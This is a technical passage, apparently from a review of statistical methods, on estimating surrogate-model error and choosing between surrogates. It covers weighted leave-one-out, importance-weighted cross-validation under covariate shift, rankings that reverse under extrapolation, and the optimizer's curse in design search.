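$$\mathrm{ISE}=\int e(x)^2\,\mu(dx),\qquad e(x)=f(x)-\hat y(x),$$

where $f$ is the simulator's true response, $\hat y$ the surrogate fitted to all $n$ runs and $\mu$ the measure that sets how much each region matters. The surrogate may be any method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the simulated outputs, which includes polynomial regression as well as Gaussian processes with fixed kernel parameters.

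The method has four steps:

1. Assume that $f$ is a draw from a Gaussian process with a chosen kernel, which need not be the kernel of the surrogate. The LOO residuals $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and the unknown error $e(x)$ are then jointly normal with mean zero.
2. Work out how their squares vary together, using the identity $E[a^2b^2]=E[a^2]E[b^2]+2(E[ab])^2$ for such variables. This gives a matrix $S$ with entries $E[e_i^2e_j^2]$ and a vector $c(x)$ with entries $E[e_i^2e(x)^2]$.
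3. Predict $e(x)^2$ by the weighted sum of squared residuals with the smallest expected squared error. The weights are $S^{-1}c(x)$. The unknown variance of the process cancels out of them.
4. Integrate over $\mu$, which gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ISE}}=\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma_i e_i^2,\qquad \gamma=S^{-1}\!\int c(x)\,\mu(dx).$$

Ordinary LOO sets every $\gamma_i$ to $1/n$. For the evenly spaced random walk, the new weights would add up to roughly a third, which removes most of the bias.

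If the surrogate is a Gaussian process with the right kernel, its LOO residuals are independent of its error at any new input, much as in the least-squares result. The residuals then provide information only about the overall scale of the function's variation. The estimated squared error at $x$ is that scale multiplied by the standard variance formula, so the kernel alone determines how the estimate varies with $x$.

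In the tests, the weighted estimate was usually much closer to the true error than LOO was. In one test, which used a 10 × 10 grid of runs and functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a polynomial surrogate had an expected integrated squared error of 0.418, but the expected LOO error was 3.373. Always estimating zero error would have had a lower mean squared error than LOO. The weighted estimate was slightly low when its kernel was about right. Even when it assumed no correlation between different inputs, its average was 0.672.

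The weighted estimate still depends on the choice of kernel. In a test with four inputs, it was far too high when the correlation length was fixed at much too large a value. Pronzato and Rendas suggest treating a weighted estimate above the ordinary LOO error as a sign of a badly chosen kernel. The weighted estimate's advantage over LOO also shrank as the number of inputs rose from two to eight, with ten runs per input.

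They also present the method as a remedy for covariate shift, since the weights depend on both the design and $\mu$. The test with pairs supports this, because the weighted estimate was acceptable for every spacing even though the runs were clustered and $\mu$ was uniform. But they created the mismatch only by varying the design inside the region, and never moved $\mu$ to a region without runs. The results are therefore good evidence that the method handles uneven coverage, but not that it works for extrapolation, where the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed kernel.

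The weighted method is also unreliable for the largest errors, as Pronzato and Rendas warn. In their tests, which used 40 runs of functions with four inputs, it strongly underestimated the 95th percentile of the squared errors over the region and overestimated the median, because it smooths the error from place to place. An engineer can use the integral as a measure of typical error, but shouldn't use the same estimates of the worst case to set a safety margin.

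### Setting the error bars when the kernel is wrong

Another way to estimate the error is to integrate the Gaussian process's predictive variance. This requires an estimate of the prior variance $\sigma^2$, and Pronzato and Rendas found the results less accurate than their weighted sum. *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) compares two ways of choosing $\sigma^2$, maximum likelihood and Cressie's cross-validation rule. The choice affects only the error bars, not the ranking by prediction error.

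When the kernel is right, the maximum likelihood and cross-validation estimates of $\sigma^2$ are both correct on average, but the maximum likelihood estimate varies less. If the true $\sigma^2$ is 1, the maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ runs has variance $2/n$, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate. The variance of the cross-validation estimate can be close to 2 in bad cases, however many runs there are.

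When the kernel was wrong enough, cross-validation became better than maximum likelihood. Bachoc used 70 runs with five inputs and found cross-validation more robust on random designs and Latin hypercubes. On a standard three-input test function with 100 runs, a kernel much too rough for the function typically made the predictive variances wrong by a factor of about 1.6 under maximum likelihood and 1.2 under cross-validation.

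On a regular sparse grid of 71 runs, however, cross-validation was less robust than maximum likelihood. The surrogate predicted each removed run from other grid points, so cross-validation selected a variance that suited predictions on the grid. When the kernel was wrong, that variance didn't suit predictions between grid points. All the test points were in the same box as the runs, so the residuals could be a poor guide even to nearby locations if those were arranged differently from the runs.

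Cross-validation also lost its advantage when it was used to set more of the kernel's parameters. On a ten-input function, with a suitable smooth kernel and a separate correlation length for each input, its mean squared prediction error was 1.21, compared with 0.86 for maximum likelihood, and its predictive variances were also less accurate. Petit and colleagues likewise found in a larger study that maximum likelihood did better overall. They suggest that earlier comparisons disagreed because each used only a few test functions and kernels. Bachoc's results support using cross-validation to set the variance when the kernel may be wrong and the design is irregular, but they don't show that it is better for fitting the whole surrogate.

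### When the bias changes the ranking

A bias that affects every candidate equally does not change their ranking, as with the invented criteria in the first section. Pronzato and Rendas tested selection on two engineering examples, a pollutant spill with 200 runs and 46 candidates and a piston with 50 runs and 50 candidates. They used 100 random, well-spread designs for each example. The candidates in each were Gaussian processes that differed only in correlation length. The table gives the average true error of the selected surrogate as a fraction of the output variance.

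| Example | Best candidate | Selected by LOO | Selected by weighted LOO | Predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutant spill | 0.197 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.775 |
| Piston | 0.00413 | 0.00447 | 0.00423 | 0.537 |

LOO greatly overestimated the errors, yet the surrogates it selected were only 21% and 8% worse than the best. Weighting reduced these figures to 14% and 2%. Both methods very rarely selected the best candidate.

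However, the candidates were closely related, so removing a run affected them in similar ways. It can affect surrogates of different kinds very differently. In the constant-curvature example, the straight-line interpolator's LOO squared error is 30 times its true squared error. For a rigid surrogate that hardly changes when one run is missing, the two errors are about equal. The rigid surrogate therefore has the lower LOO error even if its true squared error is 20 times the interpolator's.

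Pronzato and Rendas give an example where such a reversal occurs and weighting doesn't help. The true function has one input and a row of narrow bumps. One candidate is a Gaussian process and the other always predicts the average of the simulated outputs.

| Runs | Surrogate | True squared error | LOO | Weighted LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Gaussian process | 0.0097 | 0.1073 | 0.0053 |
| 15 | Average | 0.0625 | 0.0758 | 0.0610 |
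| 5 | Gaussian process | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | Average | 0.0731 | 0.095 | 0.061 |

With 15 runs, the Gaussian process is much better than the average, but LOO ranks it second unless weighting is used. Removing a run can remove most of the evidence for a bump, so unweighted LOO overstates the Gaussian process's error by a factor of eleven. Removing a run barely affects the average, so its error is overstated by only about a fifth.

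With five runs, both methods select the Gaussian process, which is now the worse surrogate. The runs are too sparse to reveal the bumps, and a smooth curve happens to predict each removed run fairly well. No weighting of the residuals can correct this, because the residuals contain no information about the bumps. Testing on a few extra runs would probably expose the problem.

The same effect was milder on the 10 × 10 grid, where LOO overstated the polynomial's expected error eightfold and that of a Gaussian process fourfold. The ranking was still right because the Gaussian process was also the better surrogate. If the polynomial had been better by less than a factor of two, its expected LOO error would still have been larger. Viana, Haftka and Steffen recommended comparing a large and varied set of surrogates by PRESS. On an evenly spread design, this risks favouring surrogates that react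 little to a missing run, a risk that tuning a single family largely avoids.

A more accurate estimate of the error doesn't guarantee a better choice of surrogate. In the one-dimensional test with ten evenly spaced runs, Pronzato and Rendas varied the surrogate's correlation length over a tenfold range. For the particular function they drew, weighted LOO was much closer to the true error than LOO was across the whole range. Yet both estimates were lowest at the shortest length, while the true error was lowest at the longest. On average over random functions, all three errors were lowest at similar lengths in the middle of the range. But an engineer has only one simulator, and either estimate may favor the wrong length when computed from ten runs of it.

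### Residuals at the edge of the design

LOO error includes a little extrapolation at the ends of the design, as the three-run example in the previous section showed. In the random-walk example, the expected squared error is $h$ at an end run and $h/2$ at an interior run. With ten runs, the two end runs contribute a third of the total LOO error.

With more inputs, the number of LOO residuals that measure extrapolation error depends on the design. On a 10 × 10 grid, only the four corner runs fall outside the convex hull of the others when removed. Nine runs with eight inputs normally form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), so every run is a corner and falls outside the hull of the others. LOO error can therefore come largely from extrapolation, but only over the distance between each removed run and the rest of the design.

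The three-run example also shows how quickly this evidence runs out. The runs were at inputs 0, 1 and 2, with outputs 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that the correlation keeps halving with each unit of distance and that the true output keeps rising by 1 per unit. The LOO root-mean-square error is 1.18. Applying the method of Pronzato and Rendas with the surrogate's own kernel gives an estimate for each input separately:

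| Input | True output | Prediction | Actual error | Error estimated by weighted LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 1.05 |

Both estimates are much too high between the runs and more than ten times too low at input 12. The weighted estimate levels off because the Gaussian process's variance does. The residuals affect only the estimate's overall scale, so they cannot correct this. If the true output had returned to zero after input 2, the three residuals would have been the same and the estimate at input 12 would have been too high.

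Edge residuals can also decide a ranking on very little evidence. Suppose there are ten runs at inputs 0 to 9, and each output equals its input. Two surrogates both join the runs with straight lines. Outside the range of the runs, surrogate A continues the slope and surrogate B holds the nearest value. Both have zero residuals at the eight interior runs. At the two end runs, A's residuals are zero and B's have size 1, so A ranks higher, with a LOO error of 0 against B's 0.2.

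At input 20, A predicts 20 and B predicts 9. If the output keeps rising, A is exactly right and B is 11 too low. If the output levels off at 10 just beyond the design, A is 10 too high and B is only 1 too low. Each model's LOO errors are the same in both cases, because the ten runs are the same.

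## Theory: shift with and without overlap between design and deployment

Ten runs between 0 and 9 contain no information about the output at 20, but deployment is often less extreme. If the design covers the deployment region, even thinly, as with a booster surrogate used mostly at high speed, a proof supports reweighting the held-out errors. Without that overlap, held-out error can reverse the correct ranking of the candidates, and reweighting cannot fix this.

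### Weighting held-out errors by the density ratio

Suppose that 80% of the booster runs are near the speed of sound and 20% are at high speed, but that engineers will use the surrogate with those proportions reversed. Surrogate A has a mean squared error of 1 near the speed of sound and 3 at high speed, while surrogate B has 2 in both regions. The plain held-out error is 1.4 for A and 2 for B, so A would be selected. In deployment, A's error is 2.6 and B's is 2.

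The density ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 near the speed of sound and 0.8/0.2 = 4 at high speed. If the engineer multiplies each held-out error by this ratio before averaging, A's average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.6 and B's is 2, which are their deployment errors.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced these weights for fitting models. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied them to the held-out errors. Their leave-one-out version is

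$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\bigl(y_i,\hat y_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the training inputs, $q$ is the deployment density and $\ell$ is any measure of loss, such as squared error.

The proof is short. The surrogate fitted without run $i$ doesn't depend on that run. Let $L(x)$ be its expected loss at input $x$. Averaging the weighted loss over all the places where run $i$ could have fallen gives

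$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int L(x)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

which is the expected loss in deployment. The weighted error is therefore right on average for a surrogate fitted to $n-1$ runs, whatever the type of surrogate and whatever the loss.

Cancelling $p$ requires overlap between design and deployment, and using the same $L(x)$ on both sides requires that the relation between input and output be the same in both. The proof also assumes that the location of run $i$ was drawn independently of the others, which is rarely true of an engineer's design. If the runs form an even grid and the surrogate will be used uniformly over the same region, every density ratio is 1, so LOO keeps its usual upward bias. The weighted LOO of Pronzato and Rendas suits such designs better.

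Engineers often know both densities, while other users have to estimate their ratio from samples. Kimura and Hino (2024) note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that these estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested selection among eleven straight lines, each fitted to the same 150 noisy observations of a curve but with a different strength of weighting. The training inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so typically only about three training points lay above the centre of the target. Over 1,000 datasets, the line chosen by plain cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for the line chosen by weighted cross-validation and 0.069 for the best candidate.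 Plain cross-validation therefore got both the ranking and the size of the error wrong, and weighting largely corrected both.

The gain was smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues also classified electrical brain signals in 14 datasets from five people, with training and test data from different recording sessions. Weighted cross-validation gave a lower error than plain cross-validation in three datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the same error in the other eleven.

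A flexible enough model may not need weights when it is fitted, because it can fit the truth everywhere the data reach. Feng, He and colleagues (2023) give this some support in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*. They prove that unweighted kernel methods, close relatives of Gaussian processes, learn at the best possible rate (up to a logarithmic factor, for squared error) when the density ratio is bounded. But as *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) points out, someone still has to choose how flexible the model should be, and the ordinary cross-validation score for that choice is biased. An engineer may reasonably leave the fit unweighted and weight only the comparison between models.

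### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the estimate depend on fewer runs. Suppose that the held-out losses are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, which is the variance of a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

losses. This number is the effective sample size. With five points of weight 10 and 95 of weight 0.5, the weights sum to 97.5 and their squares to 523.75, so the effective sample size is about 18, not 100. The five heavy points carry just over half the total weight, and a ranking of two close candidates may depend almost entirely on them.

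By the same formula, the 150 points in the straight-line test had an effective sample size of about ten. Weighted selection still did well there, probably because plain cross-validation favoured candidates that were several times worse than the best. Ten points are enough to detect a difference that large, but they may not be enough to tell two good surrogates apart.

The effective sample size can fall very quickly even when overlap holds everywhere. *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) uses an example in which the target inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1. If the training standard deviation is also 1, 100 runs have an effective sample size of about 37. If it is 0.8, the effective sample size is about two. Below about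 0.71, the variance of the weights is infinite. Strict overlap holds in all these cases, since both densities are positive at every input.

With small samples, the estimate can be right on average but too low most of the time. Suppose that one run in twenty falls in a region where the weight is 10, and that the weight elsewhere is 0.5. More than a third of designs with 20 random runs will have no runs in that region. Every weight is then 0.5, so weighting doesn't change the ranking of the models, and the effective sample size is 20 out of 20, which gives no warning of the problem. The average weight is a better warning sign because it should be about 1 and here it is 0.5.

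Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, measured this effect with training data concentrated near the middle of the target distribution. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, most of the weighted estimates were slightly too low and a few were much too high. They then used the estimates to choose a regularisation parameter, whose best value was 0.28. With two data points, the datasets with low estimates gave values about 1 too high, and the others gave values about 2 too low. The effect was smaller with four to eight points and nearly gone with 32. The problem had one input, and Kouw and Loog expect to need more data when there are more inputs.

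### Attempts to stabilise the weights

The remedy in Kouw, Krijthe and Loog uses the fact that the weights average exactly 1 under the training distribution. If the weights in a sample average less than 1, the sample probably contains too few heavy points and the estimated loss is probably too low. They therefore subtract a multiple of the discrepancy:

$$\hat R_\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[w_i\ell_i-\beta(w_i-1)\bigr].$$

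Any fixed $\beta$ leaves the expected value unchanged. The variance is smallest when $\beta$ is the covariance of $w\ell$ and $w$ divided by the variance of $w$. It is then $1-\rho^2$ times the original variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $w\ell$ and $w$, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance by about four fifths.

If every candidate had the same $\beta$, the correction would shift all the scores equally without changing the ranking. It can improve selection only because each candidate's $\beta$ comes from its own losses. In simulations with 50 training points, the correction made almost no difference over all datasets. But in the 10% of datasets where the weights varied most, ordinary weighted selection became much worse, while the corrected version did not. The correction cannot help when a sample has no points with large weights, because the data then do not show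 how the loss varies with the weight.

Another option is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example with 100 points, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 18 to 71, but it also reduces the heavy points' share of the total weight from 51% to 19%. The estimate becomes more stable and moves back towards the error on the training distribution.

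Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of several powers and average the fitted models, rather than choosing a single power. They favour combinations that stay close to the fully weighted fit without too much variance. They tested this by predicting 2024 birth weights from small samples of labelled 2016 records. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best of ten methods in the same sample, averaged over samples, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

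| Labelled births | Averaged models | Power chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weighting | Full weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.031 | 1.100 | 1.117 | 1.423 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.349 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Full weighting did worst at every sample size, although it is the only one of the four methods that fully corrects for the shift. Selection by weighted cross-validation beat no weighting every time, and averaging beat selection every time, but the margins were tiny. Averaging lets an engineer avoid ranking closely related models when the data cannot separate them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, averaging does as well as the best possible combination if no linear model fits the truth exactly. The proof requires a bounded density ratio, so it doesn't apply without overlap.

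### A ranking that reverses outside the design

Suppose the runs are spread uniformly from 0 to 4 and engineers will use the surrogate uniformly from 0 to 8. The density ratio is 0.5 at every run, so the weights average 0.5, which is the share of deployment that the design covers. The weighted error leaves out the upper half of the deployment range. Some engineers divide by the sum of the weights to reduce variance, but here that would hide the missing coverage and present the error between 0 and 4 as the error over the whole range.

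If the surrogate will be used only at $x=8$, every run has weight zero and all candidates tie with a weighted error of zero. The engineer then has nothing to go on except the unweighted errors, and these can be badly misleading. Suppose that the true output is

$$f(x)=10\,(1-e^{-x/2}),$$

which rises steeply at first and levels off at 10. The simulator has run at $x=0,1,2,3,4$, giving outputs of 0, 3.93, 6.32, 7.77 and 8.65. The candidates are a least-squares quadratic, a least-squares straight line and a surrogate that copies the output of the nearest run, averaging the two when there is a tie. The true output at $x=8$ is 9.82.

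| Surrogate | LOO root-mean-square error | Prediction at $x=8$ | Absolute error at $x=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.58 | 0.88 | 8.9 |
| Straight line | 1.77 | 18.01 | 8.2 |
| Nearest run | 1.85 | 8.65 | 1.2 |

The ranking by LOO error is exactly reversed at $x=8$. The quadratic does well between 0 and 4 because it bends to follow the flattening curve. But a quadratic that bends must eventually turn, and this one peaks just beyond the last run and then falls. The nearest-run surrogate has the largest LOO error mainly because it predicts 3.93 instead of 0 at $x=0$, which is on the steep part of the curve, at the opposite end from the target.

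Giving more weight to the runs closest to the target does not correct the selection. If the engineer uses only the residual at $x=4$, the errors are 0.83 for the quadratic, 0.88 for the nearest run and 2.28 for the straight line, so the quadratic is still selected. It has the smallest residual at every run except $x=3$, where its residual is 0.290 and the nearest-run surrogate's is 0.285. Almost any weighting of these residuals would therefore select the quadratic, which does worst at the target.

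### Why no criterion based on the design can be reliable

Someone could blame LOO for the reversal and look for a better criterion. The difficulty is more basic. Take the same curve and add a small multiple of a polynomial that is zero at every run:

$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4).$$

At $x=8$ the polynomial equals 6,720. With $c=-0.00133$, the new curve passes through all five simulated outputs and then turns down to 0.88 at $x=8$, matching the quadratic's prediction. With $c=0.00122$, it keeps rising to 18.01, matching the straight line's prediction. Both curves stay within 0.005 of the original from 0 to 4. It is just as easy to construct a true function that equals $f$ up to $x=4$, joins the quadratic smoothly a little further on, and follows it from there.

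| True curve beyond the design | Output at $x=8$ | Quadratic's error | Straight line's error | Nearest run's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 9.82 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Turns down | 0.88 | 0 | 17.1 | 7.8 |
| Keeps rising | 18.01 | 17.1 | 0 | 9.4 |

Each of the three surrogates is the best one for a different curve. The curves produce identical runs, so any criterion that uses only those runs ranks the surrogates the same way for all three curves and selects the wrong one for at least two. This applies to LOO, to any other way of splitting the runs, and to maximum likelihood. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the chances of being right for the three curves add up to one. LOO selects the quadratic, which is the best choice if the curve turns down, but the runs cannot show whether it does.

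More runs between 0 and 4 would not solve the problem, since a smooth curve can match $f$ over the whole interval and then depart from it. Knowing the deployment inputs would not solve it either. The engineer already knows that the target is $x=8$, and this doesn't help to rank the three surrogates. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that there are pairs of learning tasks that the training data cannot distinguish, although reweighting those data greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that unlabelled inputs from the target can still be valuable in some settings, where they replace many labelled examples.

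### What an engineer would have to add

Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the runs. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a property such as smoothness or steady growth that continues beyond the data, and a known mechanism. Many surrogates make such an assumption implicitly. The nearest-run surrogate assumes that the output stays constant outside the design, and the straight line assumes that the trend continues, so choosing between them for use at $x=8$ means choosing between these assumptions.

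Ranking requires much less than predicting the output. Of two surrogates, the better one at a given input is the one on the same side of their midpoint as the truth. The quadratic and the nearest-run surrogate predict 0.88 and 8.65, so the nearest run is better if the true output is above 4.76. It is also better than the straight line if the output is below 13.33. An engineer who can place the output anywhere between those two values has found the best of the three surrogates. (Putting the other two in order takes a little more, namely whether the output is above or below 9.45.)

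The next table applies this test to several kinds of added information.

| Added information | Possible output at $x=8$ | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The output is between 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | Nearest run beats straight line |
| The output never falls as $x$ rises | 8.65 or more | Nearest run beats quadratic |
| It never falls, and rises ever more slowly | 8.65 to 12.16 | Nearest run is best |
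| The slope is never steeper than 3.93 | −7.09 to 24.39 | Nothing |
| The slope beyond $x=4$ is never steeper than 0.88 | 5.13 to 12.16 | Nearest run is best |
| The output approaches a ceiling exponentially from 0 | 9.82 | The whole ranking |
| One simulator run at $x=8$ | 9.82 | The whole ranking |

An engineer who knows that the output keeps growing but with diminishing returns can identify the best surrogate here without more runs. The upper limit of 12.16 comes from continuing the last observed rise, 0.88 per unit, for another four units. An engineer who wrongly believed that the output grows in proportion to $x$ would choose the straight line and overpredict the output by 8.2.

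Bounded smoothness is a weaker kind of knowledge. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use it to estimate how well a new decision rule would perform from records made under an old rule that never took some of the actions. They use weighting to estimate the part of the answer that the records cover. For the rest, they assume only that the average outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This gives an interval instead of a single estimate, and the interval widens with distance from the data.

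The ranking then depends on $L$. The output rises by 3.93 between the first two runs, so a limit over the whole range must be at least that large, which makes the interval at $x=8$ too wide to rank the surrogates. A limit that applies only beyond the design can be smaller. Khan and colleagues recommend varying $L$ to see how strong an assumption each conclusion needs. In this example, the nearest-run surrogate is certain to be best if the slope beyond $x=4$ never exceeds 0.97. The engineer can then ask someone who knows the process whether that is plausible, which is much easier to judge than the output itself.

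Pfister and Bühlmann take the limit from the data. They assume that, outside the observed region, each slope, or each higher derivative, stays within the range it covers inside that region. This gives intervals for any smooth function, and the intervals are valid if the assumption holds. The assumption fails for the levelling-off curve, even if the engineer knows the whole curve from 0 to 4.

The slope of that curve falls from 5 at $x=0$ to 0.68 at $x=4$. If it could never fall below 0.68, the output at $x=8$ would be at least 11.35. Applying the same assumption to the curvature instead gives an output of at most 8.65. Both bounds exclude the true value, 9.82, because a curve that levels off has a smaller slope and less curvature than anything in the data. A seemingly cautious assumption, that the slope or curvature stays within its observed range, can therefore rule out ordinary behaviour.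 The curvature assumption also gets part of the ranking wrong, since it places the quadratic ahead of the straight line.

Known physics helps most when it is correct. If the output has the form $A(1-e^{-x/\tau})$, any two runs other than the one at zero determine both constants, and the prediction is exact at every distance. Even slightly wrong physics can be enough to rank surrogates correctly. The curve $14.39\,x/(x+2.66)$ also rises towards a ceiling and passes within 0.15 of all five outputs. At $x=8$ it predicts 10.80, which is about 1 too high but still puts the three surrogates in the right order. Much further out, its error approaches 4.4 because its ceiling is 14.39 instead of 10. A physical model this accurate is itself a better surrogate than the three it would be used to rank.

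One run at the target, $x=8$, gives the complete ranking there without any theory. If $x=8$ is out of reach, a run partway can still help. At $x=5$, one step beyond the design, the errors of the original surrogates are 0.5 for the nearest-run surrogate, 1.0 for the quadratic and 2.5 for the straight line. The best surrogate at $x=8$ is already first, but the other two are in the wrong order because the quadratic has only begun to fall. Using that run to choose a surrogate for $x=8$ still requires an assumption, but the assumption covers a shorter distance.

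When deployment covers a region instead of a single input, the engineer needs enough runs there to represent it. Suppose that one of two surrogates is more accurate at 80% of the deployment inputs. Comparing them on one random run from the region favors that surrogate 80% of the time, and taking the majority over five runs favors it 94% of the time. Now suppose the engineer has 95 runs in the old region and five in the new one, and will use the surrogate only in the new one. The 95 runs help to fit the candidates but have zero weight in the comparison, so its effective sample size is at most five.

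## Theory and test: when the surrogate picks the points on which it is used

In the examples so far, the engineer knew where the surrogate would be used, even if there were no runs there. In design work, the surrogate's predictions determine where it is used. The engineer scores thousands of candidate designs with it, or uses a search algorithm to find designs with high predictions, and then simulates or builds the design with the highest score. The engineer therefore relies on the surrogate's highest predictions, which are often overestimates and rarely underestimates.

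### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. Its simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the alternative with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

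The choice does no harm in that example, because the alternatives are equally good. Smith and Winkler also tried evenly spaced true values. The original paper understated the disappointment in those cases, so the figures below come from their *Correction* (2007).

| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
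| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a spacing of 1, the analyst usually makes the right choice but still overestimates its value by half a standard deviation. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the curse as an inflated estimate of value rather than a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best one to pick.

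Ranking designs by their predicted values can put them in the wrong order when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose that designs of a certain type have an average value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A surrogate predicts 10 for design A, with an error of standard deviation 3, and 8 for design B, with an error of standard deviation 1. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction moves each prediction towards the average, in this case keeping $4/(4+9)$ of A's lead over the average and $4/(4+1)$ of B's. The corrected values are 6.5 for A and 7.4 for B, so B is the better choice. Predictions for designs far from the training runs are usually less reliable, like the one for A.

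A Gaussian process already does this shrinking. Its prediction is an average over all the functions that fit the runs, so if its assumptions are right, the selected design is on average as good as predicted, however many designs the engineer searched. But this protection can fail if the kernel is wrong in the region where the search ends up.

For surrogates that don't shrink, the curse grows with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that allows for differences in true value. Suppose that the true values of $N$ candidates vary with standard deviation $s$ and the errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally. The surrogate then overestimates its top candidate by an average of

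$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,\kappa_N,$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The candidate's true value is above the average by $s^2\kappa_N/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=1$, this gives:

| Candidates | Overestimate if all are equally good | Overestimate if $s=3$ | True gain if $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
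| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 9.22 |

A larger search therefore improves the design but makes the prediction for it worse. This case is favourable because the errors have the same scale everywhere and are unrelated to the true values. When a search moves away from the training runs, the errors it finds tend to grow, and the design can then get worse too, as happens when developers over-optimise a language model against a reward model.

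### A different deployment distribution for each surrogate

Ordinary held-out runs reveal little about selected designs, as the weights from covariate shift theory show. Suppose the engineer draws $N$ designs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. A design that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of all designs is kept only if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the one kept, so the density ratio at that design is $Nu^{N-1}$.

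With $N=1{,}000$, half of the winners come from the top 0.07% of the ranking. Under these weights, $n$ random held-out runs have an effective sample size of about $2n/N$, which is about two for 1,000 runs. Overlap holds and the weighted error is right on average, but it is too noisy to use.

The weights also differ between surrogates, because each one produces its own ranking. An engineer who compares two surrogates on the same held-out runs will therefore end up using them on different designs. If the search follows the surrogate's slope out of the region with data, rather than choosing among random draws, the selected designs no longer overlap with the held-out runs.

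### How an accurate surrogate can make the worst choice

Ma and Zhao, who study when a model may replace an experiment, separate the effect of selection from all of these problems. In their first results, they use a surrogate to choose from a fixed pool of designs and calculate the surrogate's accuracy from the true values of the entire pool, so the accuracy has no sampling error and the designs tested are the same as those available.

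Even then, a surrogate with an $R^2$ close to 1 can make the worst possible choice. For example, suppose half of 10,000 designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one of the worthless designs. Its $R^2$ is 0.9995, but it selects that worthless design because its prediction is the highest. A surrogate can also make the best choice with a very low $R^2$. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 11, it selects the better design with an $R^2$ of −199.

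The next proof compares two surrogates with the same mean squared error. Suppose that one design out of 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Surrogate A's prediction is 0.2 too high or too low for every design. It predicts at least 0.8 for the best design and at most 0.2 for the others, so it chooses correctly. Surrogate B is exact except for one worthless design, for which it predicts 2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, but A's regret is zero and B's is 1, the maximum. The mean squared error can be the same whether the error is spread across all the designs or concentrated in one that the search will choose.

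They also bound the average overestimate at the selected design. Suppose that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $\sigma$. This overestimate cannot exceed the largest of the $N$ errors in the pool, which averages at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. For the lower bound, they assume that all the designs are equally good and that the errors are independent and normal, so the surrogate selects the design with the largest error. With probability of at least 63%, at least one of the $N$ errors exceeds the level that a single error exceeds with probability $1/N$.

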